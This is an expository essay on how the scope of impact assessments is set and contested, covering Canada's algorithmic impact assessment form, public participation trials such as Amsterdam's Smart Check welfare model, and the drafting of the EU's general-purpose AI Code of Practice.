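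The case for an early ruling is stronger for scope than for most other issues, because everything the assessor does afterwards depends on it. An early ruling on the tankers, even a brief one, could have saved the Board from writing a second report and the company from having its approval quashed. Making people wait does have advantages, since a regulator may correct its own mistake and early appeals can interrupt a hearing over points that turn out not to matter.

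The other common complaint is that lawsuits make assessors include too much. English officials already added topics because they feared being sued, and a ruling such as *Finch* gives them another reason to do so. The majority tried to limit this by distinguishing oil from steel. But a cautious planning officer who cannot tell which of the two a new product resembles has an incentive to ask for the extra study, because the developer pays for it and the officer avoids a lawsuit.

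These four cases don't show how often scope challenges succeed. Challengers won three of them, but the cases are prominent because they changed or clarified the law. Court records also leave out disputes in which the official gave way early, the developer changed the plan, or the residents gave up. They don't record when an assessor includes an effect to avoid being sued, although the threat of a lawsuit may have done more for residents than many rulings.

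The people who reach court are also unusual. The Tsleil-Waututh asked for $766,047 to take part in the Board's hearing and received $40,000, plus travel costs for two people. The Nation still submitted its own environmental assessment and expert reports, and had experienced lawyers from early on. A community living just as close to the tankers without those resources might never have appeared in a judgment.

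## What Canada's algorithmic impact assessments show

Canada's federal departments assess automated decision systems by filling in a standard form, without a hearing or a scoping notice. To widen these algorithmic impact assessments (AIAs), affected people have to get either the department's answers or the form changed.

### Which systems need an assessment

The form supports the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019 and applies to systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, a central agency that sets management rules for other departments, maintains the form and oversees the directive. The directive covers administrative decisions, which can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to grant a visa, pay a benefit or hire someone for a government job. It applies even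 if the system only gives a score or summary to an officer who makes the decision.

About 97 federal institutions have to comply with the directive, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Canada Revenue Agency and the armed forces do not. National security systems are also exempt, though the government encourages departments to follow as many of the rules as they safely can. The directive doesn't cover systems used only for research either. People affected by an exempt system usually have no assessment whose scope they can challenge, so they would first need to get the directive extended to cover that system.

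A senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, is responsible for the assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat sets out the process as it stands in 2026:

1. The project team fills in the form at the beginning of the design phase, ideally with legal, technical and policy staff.
2. The score puts the system at one of four impact levels, from Level I (little or no impact) to Level IV (very high impact). Higher levels bring stricter duties.
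3. The team fills in the form again before launch, to check that the answers match the system it built.
4. The department publishes this second version on the government's open data website.
5. It updates the assessment on a schedule, and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) prints the directive then in force beside a proposed revision. Neither version required a department to publish a draft assessment or invite public comments on it, so outsiders may first see an assessment when the system is almost ready to use.

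### How the form scores harm

| Part of the form | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| All risk questions | 65 | 169 |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| All mitigation questions | 41 | 77 |

The impact questions fix the kinds of harm in advance. They cover rights and freedoms; equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy; health and well-being; economic interests; and the sustainability of ecosystems. For each kind, the department picks a rating from "little to no impact" to "very high impact" and explains its choice. Other questions cover how long the effects last and whether they are reversible. A department could describe another kind of harm in its explanations, but that harm would have no rating of its own.

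The Secretariat tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. On a risk question, an effect nobody has studied therefore scores the same as a negligible one.

The consultation questions are in the mitigation half of the form. Departments report whom they consulted and when, whether the consultations revealed concerns, and how they will deal with the feedback. Suppose a department consults benefit claimants and learns of a serious harm it had missed. It earns mitigation points for consulting, but its risk score stays the same unless a question in the risk half covers that harm and someone goes back and changes the answer.

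A department can also lower its risk score without consulting anyone. It may deduct 15 per cent from the score if it earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, which means 62 of the 77. Measures other than consultation are worth 67 points, enough to qualify.

The deduction can move a system to a lower level if its score is not far above a boundary. Level II runs from 26 to 50 per cent of the maximum risk score, and Level III from 51 to 75 per cent. A system with 90 of the 169 points is at 53 per cent, which is Level III. The deduction reduces its score to 76.5 points, or 45 per cent, which is Level II. A system with 48 points would fall from 28 to 24 per cent, which would move it from Level II to Level I.

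This assumes that the impact level depends on the reduced score, which the Secretariat's published explanation leaves unclear. The Secretariat calls the score after the deduction the "current score" but bases the level on a "score percentage", without specifying which score it means. The reduced score is the more natural reading, because otherwise the deduction would have no obvious purpose. The Secretariat also warns that carrying out the measures required at a given level does not change the level, and that only a new assessment can. This warning is consistent with the deduction if the deduction counts only measures that the department has entered on the form.

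If that reading is right, dropping a level can weaken oversight. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Secretariat staff Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, explains that a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The revision proposed in 2024 kept that rule and let systems at Levels I and II decide without direct human involvement. Level I systems also need no outside review.

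Consultation can reveal harms that the department has overlooked, whereas bias tests, audit trails and a working appeals process mostly reduce harms it already knows about. The Secretariat scores both kinds of measure as mitigation, so a department can make up for not looking for missing harms by managing the known ones well. There is still a reasonable case for giving most of the mitigation points to tests, audit trails and appeals, because they may protect people better than a perfunctory consultation meeting.

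### A system that sorts visa applications

Canada's immigration department uses an automated system to sort applications from abroad for temporary resident visas. The system groups applications by complexity and finds some of the simpler ones eligible. An officer then checks whether those applicants are admissible, and only officers can refuse applications. In its algorithmic impact assessment, the department put the system at Level II and rated its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", reasoning that the system only sorts applications, automates only favourable findings and follows the law.

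*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compares this assessment with applicants' accounts. The researchers read the AIA and a review of the system by the National Research Council, a federal research agency. In September 2025 they also collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. Software sorted the posts by topic into 42 groups, and the researchers closely studied the three specific to these visas, which covered refusals, waiting times, and when and how to apply.

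The department reported consulting people inside and outside government, including academics, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner and immigration lawyers. The lawyers would have known about many of the applicants' problems, but Das and colleagues do not mention the department consulting applicants.

Applicants described waiting as a harm in itself. They were trying to plan weddings, jobs, courses and family visits without knowing when they would get an answer. One expectant mother wanted her parents with her for the birth in November. The department had already refused them once, and she feared that a second refusal would hurt their chances later. Another person saw the official processing time rise from about 210 days to more than 390.

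Das and colleagues argue that the assessment missed this kind of harm. They add that automated sorting speeds up simple cases but does little for applicants with complicated ones, who already wait longest. Many applicants also wondered whether their nationality or previous visas affected the result. The department described testing for gender bias, but the researchers found little in the assessment about nationality or wealth. Only nine of the 65 risk questions called for a long written answer, which left little room to explain such things.

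The study has important limits. The three groups made up only about 5 per cent of the posts, or roughly 160, and people who post on Reddit are not representative of applicants. The posts also cannot show that the sorting system caused the delays, which might have come from a shortage of officers or a surge in applications. The "little to no impact" rating applied only to rights and freedoms, and a lost job offer might belong under economic interests, which the form covers separately.

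The department could reply that it was assessing a sorting tool and that long waits come from the visa process as a whole. That reply depends on where the department drew the assessment's boundary, as in the pipeline example, where the boundary was the dock. If the tool moves simple applications ahead of complicated ones, it causes some of the extra waiting. Comparing waiting times before and after the tool was introduced would help settle this, but the study did not attempt it.

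The people quoted were asking other applicants for advice, not asking the department to revise its assessment. Their posts suggest that a harm was missing from it, but they do not show how officials respond to a scope challenge.

### Challenging a single assessment

To challenge a system's assessment, an outsider first needs to know that the system exists and roughly how it works. For *AI Governance on the Ground*, Kaye (2024) spoke to William Tao, an immigration lawyer in Burnaby, whose main public source on the immigration department's systems was published AIAs. He and other lawyers had asked for the department's analyses of how these systems affect different groups, with little success. The department then published one for a system that handles applications to an international youth work programme. That analysis helped the lawyers learn that travel history, medical requests and country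 of origin affected how the system categorised applicants. A lawyer who knows this can object specifically to how a department assessed the treatment of different nationalities.

Departments had published only five AIAs when Bitar and colleagues wrote their review in 2022. By August 2024 Kaye counted 22, nearly half of them from the immigration department. In November 2025 the government published a register of AI systems. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 departments and agencies. They recorded the information each entry contained about the technology, the surrounding bureaucracy and the judgment that staff exercise.

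The researchers found that departments used 86 per cent of the systems internally. The register's entries described technical functions and efficiency but had much less on staff discretion, training or how officials handle uncertain results. The researchers call this "visibility without contestability". The register fields they list include a system's purpose, users, data sources and developer, but not possible harms or whom the department consulted. Someone could use the register to find out which department to write to, but would have to look elsewhere to learn what the department left out of its assessment.

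The researchers studied the register's entries, not the systems themselves, and chose in advance which omissions to look for. Their results also don't show how many departments failed to publish a required AIA, because the register includes early projects and internal tools, many of which may not make or support administrative decisions.

Peer review is a more direct way to correct an assessment. Every system at Level II or above needs a peer review before launch, by at least one expert for Levels II and III and at least two for Level IV. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), reviewers start by checking the department's answers on the form. If they find an error serious enough to require an updated AIA, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with it. A reviewer who noticed that the department had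 underestimated a harm could therefore get the assessment changed before anyone used the system.

Affected people have only a weak claim to take part in the peer review. The guide recommends including people from affected groups in consultations on it at Levels II to IV, but only "where possible". The department chooses the reviewers and writes their instructions. Reviewers normally need five years' relevant experience, or an equivalent mix of education and experience, and must be able to get security clearance. A researcher from a union or an advocacy group might qualify, but most visa applicants would not. The department may reject the reviewers' recommendations if it gives reasons, and it can publish a summary instead of the full review.

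The choice of reviewer also affects which omissions are found. The National Research Council mainly examined the visa system's statistical methods. It suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept its decision trees because they were easier to explain. This advice was useful, but a technical review was unlikely to identify the problems of an expectant mother waiting for her parents' visas.

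### Changing the form for every department

A question added to Canada's algorithmic impact assessment form applies to every department that has to complete it, so one successful request for a new question can widen many future assessments. The form has grown from around 57 questions in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)* to 85 in a later version (51 on risk and 34 on mitigation) and 106 in the 2026 version.

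Much of this change came through periodic reviews of the directive. The Secretariat originally had to carry one out every six months, but Bitar and colleagues found this unworkable, since the amendments from the first review alone took over 18 months to finalise. The interval is now two years. The first review mainly clarified the rules and strengthened transparency, and the second led to guidance on how to interpret them. The third, in 2022 and 2023, widened what departments had to assess:

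| What the third review added | What it widened | Where the idea came from |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions about federal employees | People | Ministers' offices, academics and journalists had criticised the gap |
| Reasons for automating, including alternatives | Alternatives | Secretariat staff |
| Privacy, in a new category with equality, dignity and autonomy | Effects | Participants in the consultation |
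| Barriers for people with disabilities | Effects and people | Added to the proposals during the review |

Federal employees gained the most obvious protection. The directive had covered only services to people outside government, although news reports had shown officials using automated tools to shortlist candidates for executive posts. Bitar and colleagues cited these reports and the earlier criticism when they proposed extending the directive. Unions took part in the consultation that followed, and some participants worried about public servants losing their jobs to automation. Employees therefore had some say in the change, but according to the staff's account, other people raised the issue first.

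The addition of privacy is easier to trace to participants. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had proposed a new category of harm covering equality, dignity and autonomy, but only for federal employees. Some participants then asked for stronger links to privacy rules. According to its *3rd Review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2022), the Secretariat added privacy to the category in response. It also extended the category to everyone affected by a federal decision. The 2026 form includes all four values.

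The participants were mostly officials and professionals. The Secretariat invited more than 20 groups to the second round of consultation and received 17 written submissions. Judging by the percentages it published, about ten came from federal bodies, three from parliamentary watchdogs, two from academics and two from unions. The Secretariat also held online discussions with groups such as the Canadian Human Rights Commission and networks of federal employees from disadvantaged groups. Employees could speak through their unions and these networks, but the groups the Secretariat listed included no comparable representatives for benefit claimants or visa applicants.

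### Requests for a lasting public role

Besides a new question, several participants in the third review wanted open, inclusive ways to take part in reviews of the directive, in peer reviews, and in the design of individual systems. They asked for a standard process that included Indigenous groups, LGBT communities and others whom automated decisions might affect. They had found the government's approach inconsistent in its periodic reviews and in the consultations for individual AIAs.

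The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat responded with three smaller steps. It added more groups, including Indigenous groups and accessibility working groups, to the list that departments see when they report whom they will consult. It also promised to develop a standard process for its periodic reviews and to provide guidance encouraging departments to consult people outside government. None of these steps gave affected people a right to comment on an AIA or a permanent place in decisions about the form. The longer list may remind departments of groups they could consult, but departments still decide whether to consult them.

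Participants also asked how anyone would evaluate departments' answers, and called for external oversight to make sure departments dealt with the risks they identified. The Secretariat said it would write more guidance, require regular updates to published AIAs, and use an existing management review to check compliance with the transparency rules. This strengthened supervision within government but did not create an outside body where an applicant could complain about a harm the assessment left out.

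The Secretariat left participants' other suggestions for future reviews. These were to consider the environmental effects of automated systems, let clients ask for a non-automated service, and reconsider how many points each question was worth.

The fourth review, in 2024 and 2025, was more open. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Consultations on the 4th Review* invited feedback through an online survey between 19 November 2024 and 8 January 2025, and people could also send a written report or an audio recording. But by then officials had studied the literature, the law and other countries' policies, set the review's scope and drafted their recommendations, so people could comment on the proposals but were too late to help choose the topics.

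Several of the proposed questions would have helped with problems like those in the visa case. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) suggested these, among others:

- which groups of clients the system would affect most;
- what would happen to people whom the system wrongly included or overlooked;
- whether missing out on the system would harm anyone;
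- whether clients, journalists, auditors or parliamentary committees had already raised problems with the existing service.

The last of these would have let past complaints feed directly into an assessment. The review also proposed that departments record complaints and unexpected effects once a system was running, and use them to correct problems. An individual complaint could then reveal a harm that the original AIA had missed.

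Some proposals from this review match the 2026 form. For example, departments now have to consider how well a system performs for clients with different personal characteristics. The Secretariat's 2026 summary of the form doesn't mention people whom a system overlooks, so it is less clear whether the question about them survived. AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) asked for mandatory safety cases and continuous monitoring of advanced AI, but the 2026 process still relies on the questionnaire.

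Adding questions can also lower a system's impact level, because the level depends on the system's percentage of the maximum score. The system in the earlier example has 90 of 169 risk points before any deduction. If the Secretariat added questions worth 11 points about a harm that this system does not cause, it would still have 90 points, but out of 180, which is exactly 50 per cent. It would drop from Level III to Level II although nothing about it had changed. The Secretariat can avoid this by adjusting the points, and Kaye reports that the Secretariat has changed the scoring as it added questions.

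The reviews are good evidence that officials will expand the form when outsiders point out a gap, especially one that is embarrassing or easy to fix by adding a question. They are much weaker evidence that departments then study the new topic properly or change their systems as a result. A department can answer a question about barriers for disabled people with a "no" and a few sentences. To find out whether it did more, a researcher would have to compare its assessments from before and after the question was added and check whether the system changed.

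## Trials of public participation in AI risk assessment

Canada's immigration department does not appear to have consulted applicants about its visa-sorting system. Other organisations have directly asked members of the public what could go wrong with an AI system. The lessons of such a trial about scope depend on who wrote the question, whether participants could add to it, and what the organiser was required to do with the answers.

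The concerns raised in a trial depend on who took part. A representative sample matches the population on traits such as age, income and region, so it can show what most people worry about. But the people a system affects may be a tiny fraction of that population. A sample of 1,000 adults might include a few people who receive welfare and nobody whose application an algorithm had flagged as suspicious.

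### The OpenAI vote of 2023

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into new technologies, asked 1,000 Americans what mattered most for making AI safe. The sample matched census figures for age, gender, income and region. OpenAI joined as a "committed audience", which meant that it would attend a roundtable and then consider and respond to the findings. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes the procedure:

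1. The organisers wrote 92 statements about what people might want to make sure of, such as that a language model does not pretend to be human.
2. Participants saw two statements at a time and chose the one they preferred.
3. They could also submit statements of their own. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse, irrelevant remarks and anything they could not act on, which left 44 from participants and 136 in all.
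4. The voting software scored each statement by its wins and losses.
5. Six participants discussed their concerns with OpenAI at the roundtable.

These were the five highest-scoring statements and four of the five lowest, in paraphrase:

| What people wanted to make sure of | Score |
|---|---|
| People fully understand AI and do not rely too heavily on it | 67 |
| There is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
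| Controls check facts, detect hate speech and planned violence, and block harmful answers | 64 |
| AI helps people and does not hurt them | 64 |
| Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and its developers are open about what it does | 63 |
| People do not get too attached to chatbots as partners or friends | 37 |
| Governments regulate AI like nuclear weapons | 35 |
| AI can speak as freely as people do | 33 |
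| AI runs wild, without regulations or disclaimers | 20 |

Participants wrote all of the top five statements. *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), by Citizens Foundation, the organisation behind the voting platform, concludes that the public "expanded" an expert agenda. Participants did add to the list that people voted on, but the top concern, overreliance, was not new to OpenAI, which had already discussed it in the GPT-4 system card, its published account of that model's risks.

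The ranking also favours statements that are hard to vote against, such as one about AI helping people. Romantic attachment to a chatbot, by contrast, may matter enormously to a few people and not at all to the rest. A low score could therefore mean either that most people consider a harm trivial or that a serious harm affects only a minority. The Collective Intelligence Project concluded that people cared more about good governance than about any specific risk, but some of that difference may come from how broadly people worded the statements. Its other headline finding, that people want regulation, also needs some qualification because the comparison with nuclear weapons scored so low.

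The organisers' rule of removing statements they could not act on had a larger effect on scope. One of the statements they removed said that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. Participants therefore could not vote on doing nothing, which is a standard alternative in an environmental assessment. The organisers removed the statement because they had planned the exercise around evaluations, meaning tests of how a model behaves, and a wish to stop would not lead to a test. As a result, the exercise did not measure how many participants would have preferred to stop.

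Many of the concerns didn't fit the organisers' plan, because they were about oversight and governance. Only one of the exercise's six recommendations was for a new kind of test. The others included monitoring models after release and sharing data on how people use them. Under the testing recommendation, companies and researchers would measure overreliance, for instance by comparing how often people believe a false statement from a model and from another person. One roundtable participant, who used ChatGPT daily, compared it to satellite navigation, which had stopped people memorising routes. She worried that people would lose the ability to think critically in the same way, and said she saw herself "falling into that same trap".

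OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation. It pointed to the system card, early work on AI literacy, grants for ten teams studying public input, and its network of outside testers. It didn't name any assessment it had changed because of the vote, promise a specific new test or set a date for one. OpenAI had committed only to listen and reply, so its response met that commitment.

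That exchange does not show that any OpenAI assessment changed. If the company tested a later model for overreliance, the reason could be the vote or its earlier interest in the subject. Someone would need OpenAI's internal papers to know which.

### Asking people to imagine the uses first

*Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 295 people from varied backgrounds and let them choose which AI use to assess. Each participant imagined uses for two versions of a future AI system, one more capable than the other. Participants described the benefits of a use and the harm it might do if it failed or someone misused it. They then considered what would be good or bad about not developing it and decided whether anyone should develop it.

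Participants mostly thought of uses in personal life and society, while AI developers focus largely on business uses. Participants also named harms that complemented the experts' lists, such as a loss of trust in AI and in institutions. Some worried that people would try to use technology to solve problems that need a different remedy.

Participants' expectations of what would happen without a system significantly predicted whether they wanted it developed. This suggests that the option of not building a system, which the Collective Intelligence Project's organisers had removed, matters a good deal to how lay people judge a risk. An assessment that omits this option leaves out part of what they would weigh.

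Mun and colleagues ran the survey to show that their method could work, and called it a first step. The AI systems in the survey were imaginary, so there was no real assessment whose scope could be widened, and no developer had to respond.

### A workshop before the data are released

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, designed a procedure that would have given the public's concerns more weight. The NHS AI Lab, part of England's health service, was planning a national database of X-rays and scans for training medical AI. The institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) proposed that anyone who wanted the data should first complete an assessment, partly in front of patients.

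The applicant would start by describing the best and worst cases for its product, who might be harmed and how it could prevent that harm. The Institute expected this step to take three to five hours. An NHS committee would reject applicants who gave careless answers. Patients and members of the public would then question the remaining applicants' scenarios in a workshop modelled on a citizens' jury, and could raise harms the applicant had not listed. The applicant would revise its assessment, and the committee would decide whether to grant access. The finished assessments would go online, and applicants would update them as their products changed.

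An NHS note-taker would also write a separate account of the workshop for the participants to check. The committee would receive this account with the applicant's revised assessment, so it could see whether the applicant had dropped a harm that patients had raised. The committee could also refuse to give the applicant the data, so applicants would have risked losing access if they ignored patients' concerns. OpenAI had promised only to respond to the public's concerns.

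The committee could still decide that an added harm did not matter much. The Institute warned that such committees tend to focus on privacy and might need more expertise to judge other effects. The patients would also join after the applicant had chosen the product and written the first list of harms.

It is unclear whether anyone completed the process. The national database was still a proposal when the Institute published its design. Slides from a public dialogue on NHS data, run by the polling company Ipsos (2022), record a trial of the assessment from spring 2022. NHS England's *Governing the use of data for AI*, last edited in February 2026, still describes the trial as under way, with an older database of Covid chest scans as an example, although a notice above the description says the wider programme has finished. NHS England gives no results there, so the design shows how an organiser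 could oblige developers to respond to patients, but not whether patients would have widened an assessment.

### Welfare recipients and Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam consulted people speaking on behalf of welfare applicants before using Smart Check, a model it began designing in 2019 to select which applications to investigate. When a resident applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and may pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

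City staff presented the plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory body of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that two more meetings failed to persuade them. In March 2022 the Participation Council told the city to stop. Openresearch.amsterdam, a website that carries the city's account, lists three objections:

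- The model treated characteristics such as age as signs of possible fraud, which the members considered discriminatory.
- It used too much personal data to catch very few people. The members' letter put fraudulent applications at only about 3 per cent.
- The city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

The city removed age and other variables that might introduce bias, and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. It then went ahead with the project, and the Participation Council stopped engaging.

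Both the city and the journalists who investigated Smart Check credit the members with the change of variables, which is good evidence that these representatives of affected people altered the model. But the members had asked the city to consider not using an algorithm at all, and the city treated their advice as a list of faults to fix. Their complaint about democratic control also had some merit, because the city's elected councillors learned about the pilot only in the month that officials had planned to start it, after years of work.

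In May 2022 the city tested the model on recent applications. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one. Staff corrected this by giving some past cases more weight in the training data and others less. In the spring and summer of 2023 they ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the new version. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than foreigners, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

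The journalists also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children. Correcting the bias against migrants had made this worse for full-time parents. The city later confirmed that its bias analysis had not examined whether applicants had children. This was a gap in scope, because a more careful analysis of nationality would not have revealed the problem. One member of the Participation Council had helped found a group for women on welfare in the 1970s and might well have asked about parents. But the council's members had withdrawn before the May 2022 test, when the city still had time to add another group to the analysis.

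Accounts of the model's accuracy differ. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, it appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, while the evidence on bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly produced more investigations and was barely more likely to pick out applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports had to rely on the city to run its tests but published the resulting data, so its account is easier to check.

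Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination. Earlier that month, an outside adviser, Hans de Zwart, had recommended ending it. The elected councillors backed the decision in April 2024.

The Participation Council's members correctly predicted why Smart Check would fail, but the test results seem to have played a larger part than their advice in ending it. The city carried on for 20 months after the members told it to stop, and the project manager wanted about another year of testing even after the pilot. If the results had looked fair, the city would probably have continued. Openresearch.amsterdam calls citizen participation "crucial" to the development phase, and correctly notes that the councillors' later concerns echoed the Participation Council's.

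Unfairness also remained after the pilot ended, because the city went back to caseworkers, whose choices its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. *Researchworthiness*, the Smart Check entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, marks the model as out of use. But it still includes the city's earlier finding that the model treats most groups more equally than staff do, and it doesn't mention the Participation Council's advice or any other objection.

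In January 2024, Amsterdam abolished the Participation Council by repealing the rules that had established it, because an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The city promised a replacement and said it would consult organisations representing welfare recipients in the meantime. The notice in the city's official gazette does not connect the repeal with Smart Check, but the repeal shows how easily a city can remove an advisory body that exists only under its own rules.

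### Why general-purpose models are harder to assess together

The Participation Council could object to age as a variable because it was examining a particular model and decision. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) argue that people lose this advantage when a developer asks them about a foundation model, a general-purpose model that others adapt for many uses.

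One review covered several ways developers and researchers gather outside views on AI models. Crowd-workers rate answers, members of the public vote on rules for a model's behaviour, specialists try to make a model misbehave, and researchers work with groups such as maternal health workers or artists. Most of the efforts reviewed only consulted people or gave them a limited part in discussions. The developer still decided whether to build the model, what data to use and when to release it.

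Suresh and colleagues call this limit the "participatory ceiling" and give two reasons for it. Large companies control most of the models and have little incentive to share that control, especially if they aren't legally liable for what happens downstream. The models also aren't designed for one particular setting, so participants have to reason about abstract values. A high-school teacher can say a lot about the risks of an AI tutor in her own classroom, but much less about whether a model should put respect ahead of clarity.

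Their solution is to add two layers above the foundation model where people would have more to discuss. They illustrate it with a tool that transcribes conversations between doctors and patients:

| Layer | What it covers | How people could take part |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | The general-purpose model | Raise problems with its developer, as people already try to do |
| Subfloor | Shared data, tests and rules for one field, such as healthcare | Patient groups pool recordings of different dialects and choose which harms to test for |
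| Surface | One tool in one place | Patients and staff at a hospital decide whether they want the tool at all |

The middle layer means that hospitals don't each have to repeat the same tests. Non-profits, unions or local governments could own it and make some of the decisions that the developer would otherwise make. They could also use it to put pressure on the developer. In another example, news organisations jointly demand payment for the articles used to train a model, because no single writer has much bargaining power.

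The trials give some support to the argument about context. People voting on AI in general gave high scores to very broad wishes, while the Amsterdam members named a specific variable and got it removed. The survey by Mun and colleagues complicates this a little, because its participants supplied their own context by inventing a use. An organiser asking about a general-purpose model could supply context by giving people several concrete uses to discuss, though these couldn't cover every use.

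But context alone does not give participants power. The Amsterdam members knew exactly what the city proposed and whom it would affect, but could not stop the pilot. A hospital that refuses a transcription tool protects its own patients, but the developer can sell the same model elsewhere. Suresh and colleagues want developers to remain open to demands from the upper layers, though their examples are hypothetical and include no way to force a reluctant company to comply.

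Some harms also fall outside every field. If a criminal uses a model to empty someone's bank account, the victim may never have used the model, and no hospital or newsroom panel would represent them. Anyone raising such harms has to challenge the developer's own assessment. Suresh and colleagues include participation at that layer, but consider it insufficient without the other two.

### Experts and AI agents as substitutes

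All these trials date from 2024 or earlier, and the models available in 2026 can do far more than the chatbots people discussed in 2023. In *Discussing AI and Ethics with Local Communities* (2025), Fontes and Jansen return to Amsterdam and argue that public participation lets residents deliberate about the values and trade-offs in a city's AI systems.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 international experts to judge how severe various risks were, who was most vulnerable to them and who was responsible for dealing with them. The experts saw summaries of one another's answers between rounds. They worked from an existing classification of AI risks, which fixed most of the scope before they started. Experts can judge the severity of many technical risks better than a random sample of adults can, but when they rate a group's vulnerability, they are judging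 on that group's behalf.

*Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) uses AI agents to suggest risks. It describes participatory methods as rich in insight but expensive and hard to scale. Agents could be a cheap way to lengthen the list of risks before a workshop, so that people don't spend the day on obvious points, but they would be a poor replacement for the workshop itself. An agent might suggest that a fraud-detection model could treat parents unfairly, but a parent on welfare can also describe what an investigation does to a family, and has a reason to keep complaining if the city ignores them.

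## Who sets the scope of frontier AI assessments

Most people in those trials had no way to make a developer study the harms they named. With frontier AI, the developer usually decides which harms to assess. The European Union's AI Act limits that choice for the most capable general-purpose models. Their providers (the companies that put them on the market) must assess and reduce systemic risks. A company can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which lists risks that every signatory must assess. Whoever writes that list sets part of the scope for many companies at once, as Canadian officials do when they add a question to the AIA form.

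The European Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which took about nine months and ended in July 2025. Around 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The chairs released three drafts for comment before the final text, so readers can compare the list of risks across versions.

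### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The first draft, from November 2024, listed six systemic risks, according to *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (2025), a brief by Torchio and Goodger for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. The table below includes five of those risks and two harms that were never on the compulsory list.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
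|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Cyberattacks | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control over a model | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Large-scale manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional | Provider must consider it |
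| Privacy | Optional | Provider must consider it | Optional | Provider must consider it |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Open question | Provider must consider them | Optional | Provider must consider them |

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) kept five of the six risks and merged the sixth, the use of models to automate AI research, into loss of human oversight. It separately listed risks that signatories would consider but could decide not to treat as systemic.

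The second draft has "large-scale, illegal discrimination" on its compulsory list, although Torchio and Goodger describe discrimination as already optional in that draft. It became optional in the third draft, in March 2025, as Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) point out in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*. The third draft also turned the whole second list into risks for "potential consideration".

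In December the chairs had explained that they chose the compulsory risks partly by looking for ones that major international frameworks recognised, that a provider could assess at the level of the model, and that someone had already shown how to assess at least in part. These criteria keep a list practical, but they also make it harder to include harms that nobody has studied yet, and affected people's knowledge is most useful for those harms. Discrimination had met the criteria, so the chairs needed another reason to remove it three months later.

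The chairs' main reason was legal. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Much weaker models can also treat job applicants unfairly, so on the chairs' reading, discrimination could be serious without being systemic in the Act's sense. They added that other laws dealt with such harms better. According to *Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter sent to the Commission in late March 2025, supporters of the draft also wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used.

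The letter's signatories answered that last argument by pointing out that almost none of those frameworks seriously addressed human rights or child sexual abuse material, and that Meta's and Google's left out bias and discrimination. If the Code copied the companies' frameworks, its scope would have the same omissions.

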